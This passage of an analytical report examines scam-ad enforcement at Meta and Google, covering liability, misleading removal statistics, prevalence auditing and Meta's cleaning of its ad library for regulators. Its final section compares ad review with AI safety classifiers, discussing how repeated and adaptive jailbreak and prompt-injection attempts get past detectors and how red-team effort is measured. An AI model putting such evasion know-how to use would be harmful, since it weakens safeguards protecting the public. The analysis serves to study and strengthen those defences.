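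Legal liability can change that. If Meta had to pay $10,263 for each fraudster it missed, it would lose a net $263 each time, and the formula would give a threshold of 95%. At $22,500, the threshold would fall to 29%, the same as when the formula counts everyone's losses. Lost trust has the same effect as liability, so when Meta argues that scams are bad for its business, it is in effect claiming that lost trust costs it more than the fraudsters spend. That may be true in the long run, but in the documents staff compared the revenue from fraudsters with fines.

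Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to a November 2024 document, the $3.5 billion it earned every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". At that rate, even if Meta paid $1 billion every year, it would keep $6 billion of the $7 billion in annual revenue from these ads. Stone denied that it was company policy to act only when forced.

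Bigger fines would help, but a fine also has to depend on what the company does. If Meta expects to pay a fine whether or not it bans the next fraudster, the fine gives it no reason to do so. Taiwan's threat of a penalty for every unverified scam ad was more effective because each additional ad would have increased the total penalty.

The European Commission can consider the gravity, recurrence and duration of a breach when setting a fine, so Meta could lower its fine by improving. The maximum fine is about $12 billion, based on 2025 revenue. A one-in-four chance of paying that would be an expected cost of $3 billion, less than Meta was earning in six months from the riskiest ads worldwide.

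American courts may now be the greater threat. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled consumers about the privacy of their data, according to Horwitz and Paul (2026), in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*. In August Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with nearly all the states, which claimed that it designed its platforms to addict children. Neither case was about scam ads. But $25 billion is about three and a half years of the revenue that Meta's staff had weighed against fines, so the assumption that no settlement could exceed the income from these ads looks much less safe than it did in 2024.

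### The American lawsuits and inquiries

Public officials have brought three of the main cases. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud. Santa Clara County sued in May 2026 under California's false advertising and unfair competition laws. It wants restitution for consumers, civil penalties and a court order to change Meta's practices. Meta replied that the Reuters report behind the allegations "distorts our motives" (Wagner, 2026, *Santa Clara County is suing Meta over allegations it profited*).

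On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over scam ads. Its attorney general, Peter Neronha, alleges that Meta used what it knows about account holders to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to fraud, particularly older people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). The state is seeking a penalty for each violation, and with so many ads, even small penalties could add up to a large total. Unlike a single negotiated settlement, that total would rise with the number of scam ads. Stone called the suit "unfounded" and said that Neronha had refused to discuss Meta's protections with the company, Horwitz and Paul reported.

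Private plaintiffs have also sued Meta. The Consumer Federation of America filed a similar case in Washington, DC, a few weeks before Santa Clara County's, according to KTVU's *Santa Clara County sues Meta, alleging tech giant profited from scam ads*. In September, three people who say they lost money to crypto scams filed a proposed class action in San Francisco. They allege that Facebook or Instagram ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to send money they couldn't withdraw, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

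In June a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action against Meta over investment schemes advertised on Facebook, holding that federal securities law barred the plaintiffs' state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The judge did not decide whether Meta shares responsibility for the ads.

The larger obstacle for the plaintiffs is Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post, including ads. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Miami Herald that Meta may rely on it. The officials have tried to avoid it by suing over Meta's own conduct, including its public promises to fight scams. A decision about Google suggests that this may not be enough. In September, a federal judge in California found that Section 230 barred claims that Google had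 falsely advertised its app store as safe while it carried fraudulent crypto apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, and the case concerned apps instead of ads, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases against Meta.

The plaintiffs' more promising argument is that Meta helps write the ads. Meta's software offered Horwitz ten AI-generated ad variants, one of which invited readers to "start earning a steady weekly income with our proven system". He hadn't made that claim and couldn't use it, because Reuters bars its reporters from making false statements. A platform will find it harder to describe a promise as someone else's content if its own software wrote it. The argument's success will depend partly on how many real scam ads used such text, which isn't publicly known.

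Federal agencies have said less publicly. Meta's internal documents mention a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigation into ads for financial scams, but the agency didn't respond to Reuters' questions about it. The senators sent their request to the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2025, before the leak, 42 state attorneys general had also asked Meta for "immediate action" on investment scams.

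If one of the lawsuits survives an early attempt to dismiss it, the plaintiffs will be able to demand Meta's internal records. Those could include the fraud scores of advertisers whose ads Meta ran and any record of who changed the 95% threshold and why.

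## What the published figures can and cannot show

Google and Meta publish how many ads they remove, but not the fraud scores of the ads they run. They cite their removal figures when critics accuse them of letting scams through. When consumer groups complained to the European Commission in May 2026, Google replied that it blocks over 99% of violating ads before they run. Meta replied that it had removed more than 159 million scam ads the year before, according to Dawn's *Google, Meta, TikTok hit by EU consumer complaints*. Neither company's reply included the number of scam ads people saw.

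### Google's 8.3 billion ads

The table compares Google's totals for 2025 with those for 2024, as PPC Land reported them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion | up 63% |
| Ads restricted | 9.1 billion | 4.8 billion | down 47% |
| Advertiser accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million | down 36% |

Some of the rise in blocked ads may come from ads that Google would previously have restricted. PPC Land suspects that Google's new models now block some of these ads, though Google hasn't said so. From 2024 to 2025, blocked ads rose by 3.2 billion while restricted ads fell by 4.3 billion, so the combined total fell from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion.

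Google links only about 7% of the blocked ads (602 million) and 4 million of the suspended accounts to scams. It blocked 327.8 million ads under its financial services policy and 270.7 million under its gambling policy. Some of those ads probably came from honest firms without the right certificate, and one ad can count under several policies. If a ring submits 50 versions of an ad and Google blocks them all, Google's count also rises by 50, even though the ads reached no one.

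The drop in suspensions is harder to interpret. Google says it made 80% fewer wrongful suspensions in 2025. If that accounted for the whole drop of 14.3 million, Google would have wrongly suspended about 18 million accounts in 2024, or 46% of all suspensions that year. That seems far too many, so Google probably also suspended fewer advertisers who had broken its rules. Perhaps fewer of them opened accounts. Google may also be removing individual ads where it used to suspend the whole account, since Sharma, its head of ad safety, partly credits enforcement "at a more granular level" for the improvement, according to EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*.

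### What the 99% is a share of

Google words its best-known claim in two ways. In one, it blocked over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ran. In the other, it stopped over 99% "of the 8.3 billion ads we blocked or removed" before anyone saw them. The second claim is much weaker because it leaves out violating ads that Google never detected. It also implies that up to 83 million ads were seen before Google removed them.

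Suppose a platform blocks 99 million scam ads at submission, removes 1 million after they have run, and never detects another 20 million. It can truthfully say that 99% of the scam ads it caught never ran. But fraudsters submitted 120 million, so it blocked 82.5% of all the scam ads submitted.

Even a true catch rate of 99% doesn't show that users are getting safer. The figures below are invented.

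| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads submitted | 100 million | 400 million |
| Share blocked | 99% | 99.5% |
| Scam ads blocked | 99 million | 398 million |
| Scam ads that run | 1 million | 2 million |
| Victims' losses, at $50 per ad that runs | $50 million | $100 million |

The platform has halved its error rate and blocked four times as many ads, yet victims lose twice as much. This could easily happen now that generative AI has made new ads so cheap to produce. Conversely, if fraudsters submitted only 50 million ads, a platform that still blocked 99% would report half as many removals as in the first year, and would look less diligent even though its users were safer.

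### Meta's removals and complaints

Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This is a weaker claim than Google's, because an ad counts towards the 92% even if thousands of people saw it before Meta removed it, as long as none of them reported it. A reporting tool that discouraged people from reporting ads would therefore raise the figure.

The other 8% comes to about 12.7 million ads. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law, says its reports alone led Meta to remove 26,255 pages with about 5.9 million ads in 2025 (SecurityBrief UK, *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports*, 2026). If the two counts were comparable, one small organisation would account for almost half of all the scam ads that Meta removed worldwide after a report. They probably aren't comparable, because either Debunk.org's estimate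 includes ads that had already finished running or Meta counts the removal of a page differently.

The fall in user complaints is better evidence, because it at least concerns ads that people saw. Meta spokesman Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, according to Horwitz and Tham. Google said it had suspended more than 700,000 accounts over ads that impersonated public figures, and that reports of such ads had fallen by 90%, according to PPC Land.

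The number of complaints depends on how many people see scams, recognise them and report them. If scams become more convincing, complaints fall while losses rise. Platformer questioned how much to celebrate the fall in scam reports to Meta, given how Meta's own staff said the company handled them. According to the American Society of International Law, the European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content took too many steps.

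Still, 58% is a big drop, and there is no public evidence that reporting became much harder during those 18 months. Some of the drop probably reflects a real decline in scams. To judge how much, outsiders would need the number of complaints and the number of ads shown, not just the percentage change.

Complaints about scam ads could rise in 2027 even if scams don't, because reporting may get easier. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission bound Meta to its promise to let EU users reach a reporting tool in two clicks, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026).

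Meta has published little about how accurate its ad review is. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, cites a Greek fact-checking group's finding that Meta's August 2024 risk report didn't evaluate its automated review. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Nearly all of the content in that total was never a candidate for removal, so the figure doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes. It also isn't specific to ads.

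### Gen's one in three

In an outside estimate, Gen classified 4.51 million of the 14.57 million ads it collected from Meta's platforms, or 30.99%, as leading to a scam, phishing or malware. Each day for 23 days, it collected ads with English text that were running, or had recently run, in the EU and the UK.

That figure is a share of ads, and most of the scam ads had very few views. Gen also published the view counts, so readers can calculate the scam ads' share of views, which is what matters to users.

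| | Ads | Views | Views per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest scam advertisers | 2.53 million | 58 million | 23 |
| Other scam advertisers | 1.98 million | 246 million | 124 |
| Everyone else | 10.06 million | 10,456 million | 1,039 |

Scam ads received 304 million of the 10.76 billion views, or 2.8%, but Gen's opening paragraph gives the figure 30.99%. Both figures are correct, but 2.8% is the prevalence. A user who saw 35 of these ads would on average have seen one scam, not the eleven that 30.99% would imply. Gen sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in the more alarming number.

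The headline figure also depends heavily on ten advertisers. Without them, the scam share of ads falls from 31% to 16%. Fraudsters can inflate this share further, without harming more people, by splitting one campaign into thousands of tiny ads. Such splitting still matters for enforcement, because advertisers averaging 250,000 scam ads each should be easy to notice.

Even the 2.8% figure is uncertain, because Gen labelled ads with its own threat intelligence and classification software and gives no error rate. If Gen wrongly flagged ads that accounted for 1% of the views of legitimate ads, about 105 million of the 304 million scam views would be errors. Any scams Gen missed, including some that cloaking may have hidden, would make the true figure higher.

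The English-only sample also makes the result hard to apply to Europe as a whole. More than half of the scam views were in the UK, although the EU has several times as many people. Gen was looking for e-commerce scams, phishing, malware and similar threats, so an unlicensed casino that pays its winners might not count. The study is therefore a poor guide to how common banned gambling ads are.

### Other outside counts

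*Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025) is a study for Austria's media regulator. The researchers searched Meta's ad library for keywords linked to eight kinds of fraudulent or problematic ad. In three months they found 634,041 ads, of which 448,699 were for online gambling and 83,216 for investment fraud. If gambling ads are treated as a licensing matter rather than fraud, the total falls by 71%.

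The ads that Auer and colleagues found reached about 1,600 people each across the EU, more than 20 times the average views of Gen's scam ads, so the two studies evidently found very different kinds of ads. Auer and colleagues call their total a conservative lower bound, which is reasonable because keyword searches miss ads that use other words. But they didn't count the honest ads that ran over the same period, so their total can't be used to work out what share of ads were dishonest.

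The study found that Meta had already removed 62.4% of the ads by the time the data was collected. Meta can fairly cite this as evidence that it catches many scams. But these ads had reached people first, often during a run of only days or hours, so the figure can include ads that may have harmed people before Meta removed them.

Juniper Research's *Protecting Users from Scam Ads* (2026) estimates that scams made up one in ten ads shown to European social media users in 2025, or 993 billion views. That is more than three times Gen's share of views. Juniper, a market research firm, modelled the market rather than sampling and checking ads, so its figure depends on its assumptions. It puts scams at 10% of both views and ad revenue, which suggests it assumed that fraudsters pay the same price per view as other advertisers, but Meta charges suspected fraudsters more.

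*Social media companies made €32m serving scam ads to Irish users* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that Revolut, a financial company, commissioned the research. Payment firms have to refund many fraud victims, so Revolut benefits if governments blame platforms. The estimate is close to the 10.1% share of revenue in Meta's leaked figure, but that doesn't confirm it, because the leaked figure also covers banned goods.

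Consumer groups ran a different kind of test, reporting 893 ads they considered fraudulent to Meta, TikTok and Google in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026. Google removed 60% of the ads reported to it and TikTok removed 21%, according to BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers*. TikTok said another 37% were gone before it could review them. Across all three companies, 27% of the ads came down, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

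The groups chose these ads because they looked fraudulent, so the results don't measure how common such ads are. They show how the companies respond once somebody reports one. Google's 60% and its 99% can both be true, because the 99% covers ads that Google caught by itself, while the groups reported ads it had missed.

None of these studies covers the ads that other companies place on news sites. *How scammers use ads to target you on trusted websites*, by the British consumer group Which?, describes several that the group found by hand, including one placed by the advertising company Taboola that led from Yahoo's site to a fake BBC article promoting a crypto trading platform. If scam ads on Meta fell because fraudsters had moved to networks like Taboola's, Meta's figures would improve but the public would be no better off.

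Victims' losses would reveal such a shift. Americans reported losing about $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, $794 million of it on Facebook, according to The American Bazaar. But many of those scams began with a message or an ordinary post, and many victims never report their losses. Loss figures can help check whether a fall in scam ads has helped anyone, but they can't measure how far the number of ads has fallen.

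### How Meta cleaned up its ad library

Most outside evidence about Meta comes from its ad library. Most researchers search it by keyword, and so do regulators. In 2024 Meta learned that Japanese officials were using such searches as a "simple test" of how well it tackled scams, according to the Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management. Japan was considering whether to make Meta verify all its advertisers.

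Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found from the library and from Facebook and Instagram. After a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, "hitting zero for the last four days of the sprint". A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the verification rule.

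Meta then extended the method to other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, using a list of likely search terms for each country. The documents describe the aim as changing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the approach "regulatory theater".

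Stone replied that removing scam ads was not misleading. He said Meta's teams check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer on the platform.

He is right that the deletions were real and protected some users, but they don't support his conclusion about the platform as a whole. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country and 1,000 of them contain words that regulators search for. If Meta deletes those 1,000, regulators will find no scams, while users still face 9,000. Meta would have had a better defence if it had also checked a random sample of other ads and found a similar decline in scams.

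Two changes to the library make trends harder to read. Searches now show only active ads by default, which leaves out scams that Meta has already blocked. Meta's systems also re-review every ad that appears in a new search. This helps users by catching scams the first review missed, but it means a researcher's search can get ads removed. Repeating the search a week later may therefore find fewer scams even if fraudsters are just as active.

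Auer and colleagues also found that text searches missed some fraudulent ads that were visible under the advertiser's name. The researchers had to drop several celebrities from their keyword list because searches for those names found nothing, although they knew relevant ads existed. The Japanese method can't explain the missing results, because it deleted ads entirely, but a fault in the search software might. Other ads that the researchers had documented later vanished from the library, although EU law requires platforms to keep a record of each ad for at least a year after it last ran. The name of the payer is also unreliable, because advertisers can type in anything, and some fraudsters had entered "facebook".

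The library is still useful. If a search finds 500 ads for one illegal casino, Meta approved those 500 ads, and the clean-ups don't change that. But a drop in search results is now very weak evidence that scams are falling.

Outsiders have found much less about Google than about Meta, partly because Google's ad library lacks the easy keyword search that Meta's offers. Meta's managers considered removing keyword search but kept it because they feared how regulators would react. Meta would have avoided much of this criticism if it had never offered the feature.

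### How to measure prevalence

A good measurement would start with a random sample of ad views, perhaps 10,000 drawn from the platform's record of every ad it showed in a country in a given month. An ad with a million views would be a million times as likely to be picked as an ad with one, so a fraudster couldn't change the result by splitting a campaign into many ads with few views each. The platform also couldn't prepare for the audit by removing banned ads only from the results for particular search terms.

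For a true prevalence *p* and a sample of *n* views, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 3% of views are of scam ads, an estimate from a sample of 10,000 views has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. The estimate would usually fall between 2.7% and 3.3%, which is precise enough to detect a one-third drop from one month to the next. Rare categories, such as loan fraud, would need a larger sample.

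The auditor then has to judge each ad by what a customer would get. Staff should open the landing page from an ordinary home or phone connection soon after the ad ran, and check financial and gambling firms against the regulator's list. Volunteers could provide a check on cloaking by letting software record the ads and pages on their own devices. They shouldn't replace the random sample, though, because Meta's software shows more scams to people who click on them, and volunteers are probably warier than most people and so would be shown fewer.

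Some frauds become obvious only later, so staff should review the same ads again after a month, when complaints and police reports have come in. They should also record separately whether each ad broke the platform's rules and whether it was fraudulent. Meta judged that most of the scams Singapore's police reported broke none of its rules, so a measure based only on the rules would have counted them as good ads.

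Labelling errors matter more than they might seem to, because scams are a small share of all ads. Let *c* be the share of scams that staff recognise and *f* the share of honest ads they wrongly label as scams. If they label a share *q* of the sample as scams, the true prevalence is

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose staff recognise 80% of scams and mislabel 1% of honest ads as scams. If 3% of the sampled ads were scams, staff would label 3.4% of the sample as scams, and nearly three in ten of those labels would be wrong. If better training cut the mislabelling rate to 0.5%, the measured figure would drop to 2.9% even though the ads had not changed. To correct for this, the auditor needs to estimate both rates by giving some of the ads to experts who have much more time to investigate.

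Meta's prevalence figures for other content can change when reviewers label samples differently. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% late in 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected labelling.

The labels also have to be independent of the system being tested. Meta says it is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models review the ads and label the sample, they will tend to miss the same scams, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Human labellers should at least check a random subset of the model's labels, without seeing the score that ad review gave each ad.

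Reviewing the sample would take a modest amount of work. At ten minutes an ad, 10,000 ads would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Producing a monthly figure for one country would take about a dozen staff. Getting access is harder, because outsiders can't draw the sample without the platform's records. ASIL reported that in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok gave researchers inadequate access even to public data.

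With that access, an auditor could also compare the finished labels with the fraud score each ad had when it ran. This would show whether the platform had failed to recognise the scams or had suspected them and shown them anyway.

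## What ad review shows about classifiers as safeguards

Companies that run AI models use classifiers much as ad platforms do. The classifier checks each request and blocks those that appear to be for help with harmful projects such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A person whose request is blocked can try again, just as a fraud ring can submit another ad, so a high block rate is less reassuring than it sounds in either setting.

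### What retries do to a block rate

Let *q* be the chance that a single banned ad passes review. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so at least one passes with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Block rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99% | almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

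If each attempt has probability *q* of passing review, a ring needs an average of 1/*q* attempts for each ad that runs, or 100 attempts at a 99% block rate and 1,000 at 99.9%. If attempts were free, even a 99.9% block rate would not stop a ring.

### When a ring gives up

Let *V* be what a ring expects to earn from an ad that runs, and *c* the cost of one attempt. That cost includes the account the platform may ban, the creative and the time lost. Another attempt is worth making while *qV* > *c*, or equivalently while

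*V* > *c* / *q*

The right-hand side is the ring's average spending per ad that runs. In the invented example below, each attempt initially costs the ring $3 and has a 1% chance of passing, and each ad that runs earns $500.

| Defence | What changes | Cost per ad that runs | Earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | $300 | $500 | $200 |
| Better classifier | Block rate rises from 99% to 99.5% | $600 | $500 | −$100 |
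| Identity checks | An attempt costs $6 | $600 | $500 | −$100 |
| Faster removal | Each ad earns half as much | $300 | $250 | −$50 |

Here, raising the classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point has as much effect as doubling the price of an attempt. If a platform's classifier is already good, it may well be cheaper to improve something else, such as by making each attempt more expensive for the advertiser.

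Each attempt costs a ring much more when an account can survive fewer blocked ads. If a ring pays $24 for an account that lasts until its eighth blocked ad, as small advertisers' accounts could at Meta, each attempt costs $3. If the first blocked ad ends the account, each attempt costs $24, and the ring spends $2,400 per ad that runs. The stricter rule would also ban many honest advertisers over a single mistake, so it only makes sense for new accounts or very clear violations.

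Instant review protects users, but it also saves a fraudster a day's wait per attempt. Google can offset that by counting refused drafts against the account.

### When attempts affect one another

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of passing, regardless of earlier results. A 99% block rate could instead mean that 1% of scam designs always pass and the rest never do. The chance that at least one of a hundred copies of a design passes would then be 1% instead of 63%. But once a ring found a design that worked, every copy would pass, and *V* would be much larger. Against such a ring, finding the copies quickly may help more than improving the first review.

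The chance of getting past a safeguard with repeated attempts depends on whether all scenarios are equally vulnerable or only a few are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of an AI model against 1,810 prompt injection attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for an earlier model. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, that would imply a 0.6% chance of success per attempt and about a 45% chance of at least one success in 100. If attacks succeeded almost immediately in a few scenarios and never in the others, the chance over 100 attempts would still be 8.5%.

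*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker can revise a request after each refusal while the typical defence stays the same. Both fixed defences it tested failed against two attack methods that adapt in this way.

An attacker who learns even a little from each failure is much more likely to get through eventually. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing, and each failure raises the chance of the next by 0.1 percentage points. Over 50 attempts, the attacker has a 73% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% if the odds had stayed at 0.1%. A defender can lower the odds again by retraining the classifier on failed attempts or linking them to one person.

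### Rules that people can respond to

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem, in which people know the rule and change themselves to satisfy it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant can then change some of its features at a cost. The Jury wins if its decision matches the Contestant's true class before the changes. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant that would otherwise be rejected makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

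Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. Once the school uses this for admissions, parents can buy books to get their children in. Suppose the school wants children whose homes had at least 100 books before any such buying, and a place is worth the price of 60 books to every family. The school should then require 159 books. A family with 100 will buy another 59, while a family with 99 would have to buy 60 and gain nothing.

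The school now sorts families correctly, but the families it wanted may have to buy 59 books they don't need. Ad platforms burden honest advertisers in the same way when they distrust new accounts. If fraudsters respond by buying three-month-old accounts and the platform then requires accounts to be six months old, honest newcomers have to wait six months.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to choose the rule when the cost of a change has a simple form, roughly an amount that depends on the new state minus an amount that depends on the old one. For arbitrary costs, the problem is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a locally best rule.

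In their experiment with spam on a Brazilian review site, spammers could easily reword a review, but removing its link to malware would defeat its purpose. A classifier that accounted for how willing spammers would be to change each feature beat a standard one, even when those estimates were somewhat wrong and spammers did little gaming. Ad review should likewise rely most on what an advertiser can't remove without defeating the ad's purpose, such as the phrase "not on GamStop".

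Hardt and colleagues also reject secrecy as "not a robust solution", since outsiders, fraud rings included, can often infer a rule from its decisions.

A platform can also check whether a claim is true, which the original game leaves out. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add checks with a chance *p* of catching a fake and a loss Δ for anyone caught. If *D* is what the applicant saves by faking instead of taking the honest route, faking stops paying when

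*p*Δ ≥ *D*

In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential for 0.6 or invent assets for 0.2, and being caught costs 2. At a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A 20% chance would be enough to deter faking, and checking beyond that mostly adds expense and false accusations.

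This helps explain why the same check works differently on different advertisers. A licensed broker has a lot to lose, so Δ is large and occasional checks may be enough. An unlicensed casino could at least get a licence and advertise honestly. A fake investment fund has no legitimate business to advertise, and it often loses little more than an account when the platform catches it. Its Δ is so small that the chance of detection has to be high for checks to work.

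Only the product of *p* and Δ matters to the applicant, so a firm can choose between frequent checks with mild penalties and rare checks with harsh ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers the harsh option if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, although society would be better off with the mild one. The firm in their model wants only accurate decisions at low cost and, unlike Meta, doesn't earn money from applicants who cheat.

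### Testing a defence against people who adapt

The usual way to test a classifier is to run it on a fixed collection of past attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences for language models, tailoring the attacks to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though in most of the original evaluations almost no attack had succeeded.

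Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors that flag suspicious text, which makes them the closest to ad review. Automated attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded every time on a subset of the tasks, compared with 69% for an automated search.

The attackers had advantages that a fraud ring lacks. Their automated search could see the detectors' confidence scores, while an ad platform gives only a decision and a reason. The researchers also deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. We can therefore learn a lot about *q* from their results, but little about *c*. They still consider detectors worth having, because detectors block unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

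Newer tests are closer to the conditions of ad fraud. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker tries to lure a web-browsing AI agent to a landing page and get it to sign in, grant a permission or download a file. The attacker knows the defence's rules but can't inspect the model, and has up to 10 rounds to refine each attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also recording how much useful work the defended system still does and how often it asks the user for approval. Without these measures, a defence could score perfectly by blocking everything.

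Meta's and Google's published results would be much more convincing if they came from tests like these.

### How AI developers measure the effort

Some AI developers have gone further and measured how hard people have to work to get past their classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A check that takes very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a slower classifier. The final score combines the results of both.

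Combining the internal check with a separate classifier works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 1% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the internal check's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

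Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the new system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. No attack got answers to all eight. Testing of an older version found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The observed rate fell from about 1 in 53,000 attempts to 1 in 198,000, but a single success is weak evidence of improvement. If the new system were no better than the old one, testers would still have found one weakness or none about 12% of the time.

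Hours are probably a better measure than attempts, because the testers learned as they went. The company paid for an average of 1,736 hours of work per serious weakness. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that would cost about $174,000, far more than most scam ads could earn. But the one successful attack took only 30 hours, or $3,000 at the same wage. Skilled outsiders also used automated tools and a lot of effort to find attacks that worked on all the questions against an intermediate version.

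*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn this kind of measurement into an estimate of risk. In its example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to attack the system and get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each tester fulfils in a given time. It then compares the time required with how long would-be attackers are likely to spend, and uses this to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

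This is essentially the profit condition, with effort in place of money, and each safeguard affects the calculation. Identity checks and bans add time, which the developer can measure separately by having a second team try to replace banned accounts. Frequent retraining reduces how long any successful method keeps working. If such methods become cheap enough for an amateur to buy on the black market, the developer can buy them too.

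Ad platforms could copy this almost directly by paying people to get fake investment ads approved, stopping the ads before the public sees them, and recording the money and hours spent on each approval. Comparing these figures with what real scam rings earn would show whether review deters anyone.

Outside tests suggest that the effort needed to get past a safeguard can rise quickly when a developer works at it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found attacks that override safeguards across many kinds of request in every system it tested. For biological misuse, however, the expert time needed to find such an attack rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, credits such gains to engineering investment and found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance. He estimates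 that breaking a safeguard takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A safeguard can evidently be strong where a company has concentrated its effort and weak almost everywhere else, so Google's success in blocking one kind of banned ad may be little evidence that it can block another.

### Who pays for a wrongful block

The AI classifiers make a very different trade-off from Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version refused 500 requests per million (0.05%) in a trial on real traffic. If one request in a million were a serious attempt to build a weapon, at least 499 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes.

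The threshold for refusing a request should be much lower than the threshold for banning an advertiser. A wrongly refused user loses a few minutes or gets a weaker answer, while a wrongly banned shop can lose its income. Failing to refuse can also do far more harm than missing a bad ad, because a successful weapon could kill a great many people.

Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company deliberately blocks cybersecurity requests that it knows are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", an attack that gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless material. A blocked request goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets some help. Ad platforms have no obvious equivalent of that fallback for a fake investment fund, although they can pause a suspect's ads.

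Honest users complain when classifiers block legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company changed classifiers that had been diverting ordinary questions about health and biology, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its safeguards might flag legitimate security work. AI developers therefore face the same commercial pressure as ad platforms to block less, though they start from a much more cautious position.

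### How many failures are too many

The harm from scam ads is roughly proportional to the number that run, so a platform that halves that number does a lot of good even if thousands remain. The important quantity is the expected number of successes, *nq*. With a weapon that could kill thousands, the first success may be a disaster, so the chance of at least one success matters more.

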